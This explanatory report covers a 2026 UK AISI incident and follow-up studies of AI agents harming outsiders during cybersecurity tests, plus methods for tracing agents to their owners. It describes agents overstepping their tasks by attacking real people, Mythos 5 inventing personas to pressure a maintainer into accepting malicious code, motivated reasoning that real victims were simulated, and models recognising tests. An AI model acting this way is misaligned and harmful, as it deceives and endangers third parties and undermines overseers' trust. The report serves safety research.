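In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive strangers to complete a task in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Nobody had told the agent to do this or specifically told it not to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

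In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. The prompt doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because it sometimes acted the same way when it had the right instructions.

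Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company considered the behaviour severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed this incident and three others to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and they engaged in motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward whatever conclusion lets it continue. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had described the real people it was targeting as simulated.

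### Knowing that the victim is real

If Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the original run from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet connection was real. The model then continued in a simulation, where it couldn't affect anyone.

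The added information did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 still attacked every time with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it about the situation separately, with about four additions it said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. A developer who tested these models only by asking them about harm would have been misled about how they act.

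When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, on top of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction prevented most of the attacks, whereas information about the victim had prevented none. This is a bad sign for avoiding side effects, since agents should also avoid harms that nobody thought to forbid.

Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, so they suspect motivated reasoning. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

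Motivated reasoning could also defeat a penalty for harming others. Suppose an attack would add 10 to an agent's task reward and cause a real maintainer a loss of 100. Under the expected-value version of the reward in *Be Considerate*, with a caring coefficient of 1, the agent will attack if it thinks the maintainer has less than a 1 in 10 chance of being real. An agent that convinces itself the chance is that low can therefore harm a real maintainer and still score well. The worst-case version would count the full loss unless the agent put the chance at exactly zero.

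### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the problem went beyond one run. Each challenge had a permitted target, but the model could also try to attack people outside the task. The challenges therefore tested what models do when finishing a job conflicts with a stranger's interests. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it didn't.

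| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
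| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than the other model's. It held back mainly because it expected an attack to be difficult, so it might attack if attacking became easier. The replay of the July incident supports this, since it began after Mythos 5 had done most of the groundwork and GPT-5.5 frequently went ahead with the attack. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also attacked far more readily in the replay than in the 100 scenarios, so a low rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

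Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also raised the possibility much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may give more weight to outsiders' interests, or they may only be better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. Its attacks were still outside its assigned task.

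A test with controlled scenarios can compare models and show what changes their behaviour, but the rates it measures apply only to those scenarios. The scenarios here were all cybersecurity challenges that began after earlier attempts had failed. An assistant booking a restaurant has much less reason to treat a stranger as an obstacle.

The incident involved a real maintainer and real malicious code, so it avoids the problem of simulation. It shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the 10 runs out of 122 came from a setup the public can't access.

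Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. A useful incident rate would count only the transcripts in which such harm was possible, and the scan found signs of possible internet access in only 9.2 million. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts would therefore be misleading.

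### Tracing an agent to its owner

Someone harmed by an agent may be unable to find out who is responsible. The maintainer in the July incident was dealing with invented people. The truth came out because AISI's own security team noticed unusual traffic, investigated it and contacted those affected. A less careful owner might not have noticed the traffic, or might have kept quiet about it.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why outsiders find it hard to trace an agent. The victim can see what the agent did but not which account controls it. The company that supplies the language model has records linked to the account but can't see what the agent did with the model's output. In another incident in 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in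 the traffic identified OpenAI. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

Tracing an agent to its owner matters even when nobody intended harm. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to stop customers from cancelling a service. It finds that making people feel guilty works, and sends more and more such messages until they amount to harassment. The owner may not know this is happening. If a victim could reach the owner through the model supplier, the owner could correct the agent's instructions, or the supplier could suspend the account.

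If an agent's owner is unknown, its victims also have nobody to claim compensation from. The owner then benefits from the agent's work while others bear the harm, as with any negative externality, and has little financial reason to make the agent more considerate. The methods described earlier for dividing blame don't solve this, because they start from a list of the agents involved and don't identify their owners.

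Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place distinctive text where the agent will read it. For example, it could put an unusual reference code in a reply to one of the agent's messages. The body then asks the model supplier to search its records for that code within a short period. This lets the supplier identify the account without every agent having to reveal its owner all the time. The method worked almost perfectly in tests where the owner wasn't trying to avoid detection. For owners who do try, the researchers use text containing information the agent needs for its task, so removing it would make the agent less effective.

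The method can't trace agents whose owners run the language model themselves. It requires suppliers to keep records of what their customers' agents read, and it requires someone to get a message to the agent while it is still active. The method may therefore fail to trace an agent that does its damage in a single visit and never returns.

A successful trace identifies only an account, so a court or regulator would still have to decide how much blame belongs to the account holder, the model's developer, or someone who tricked the agent into misbehaving. In the July incident, everyone knew which organisation had run the agent, but the harm it attempted had several causes, including AISI's decision to allow internet access and the way Anthropic had trained the model.
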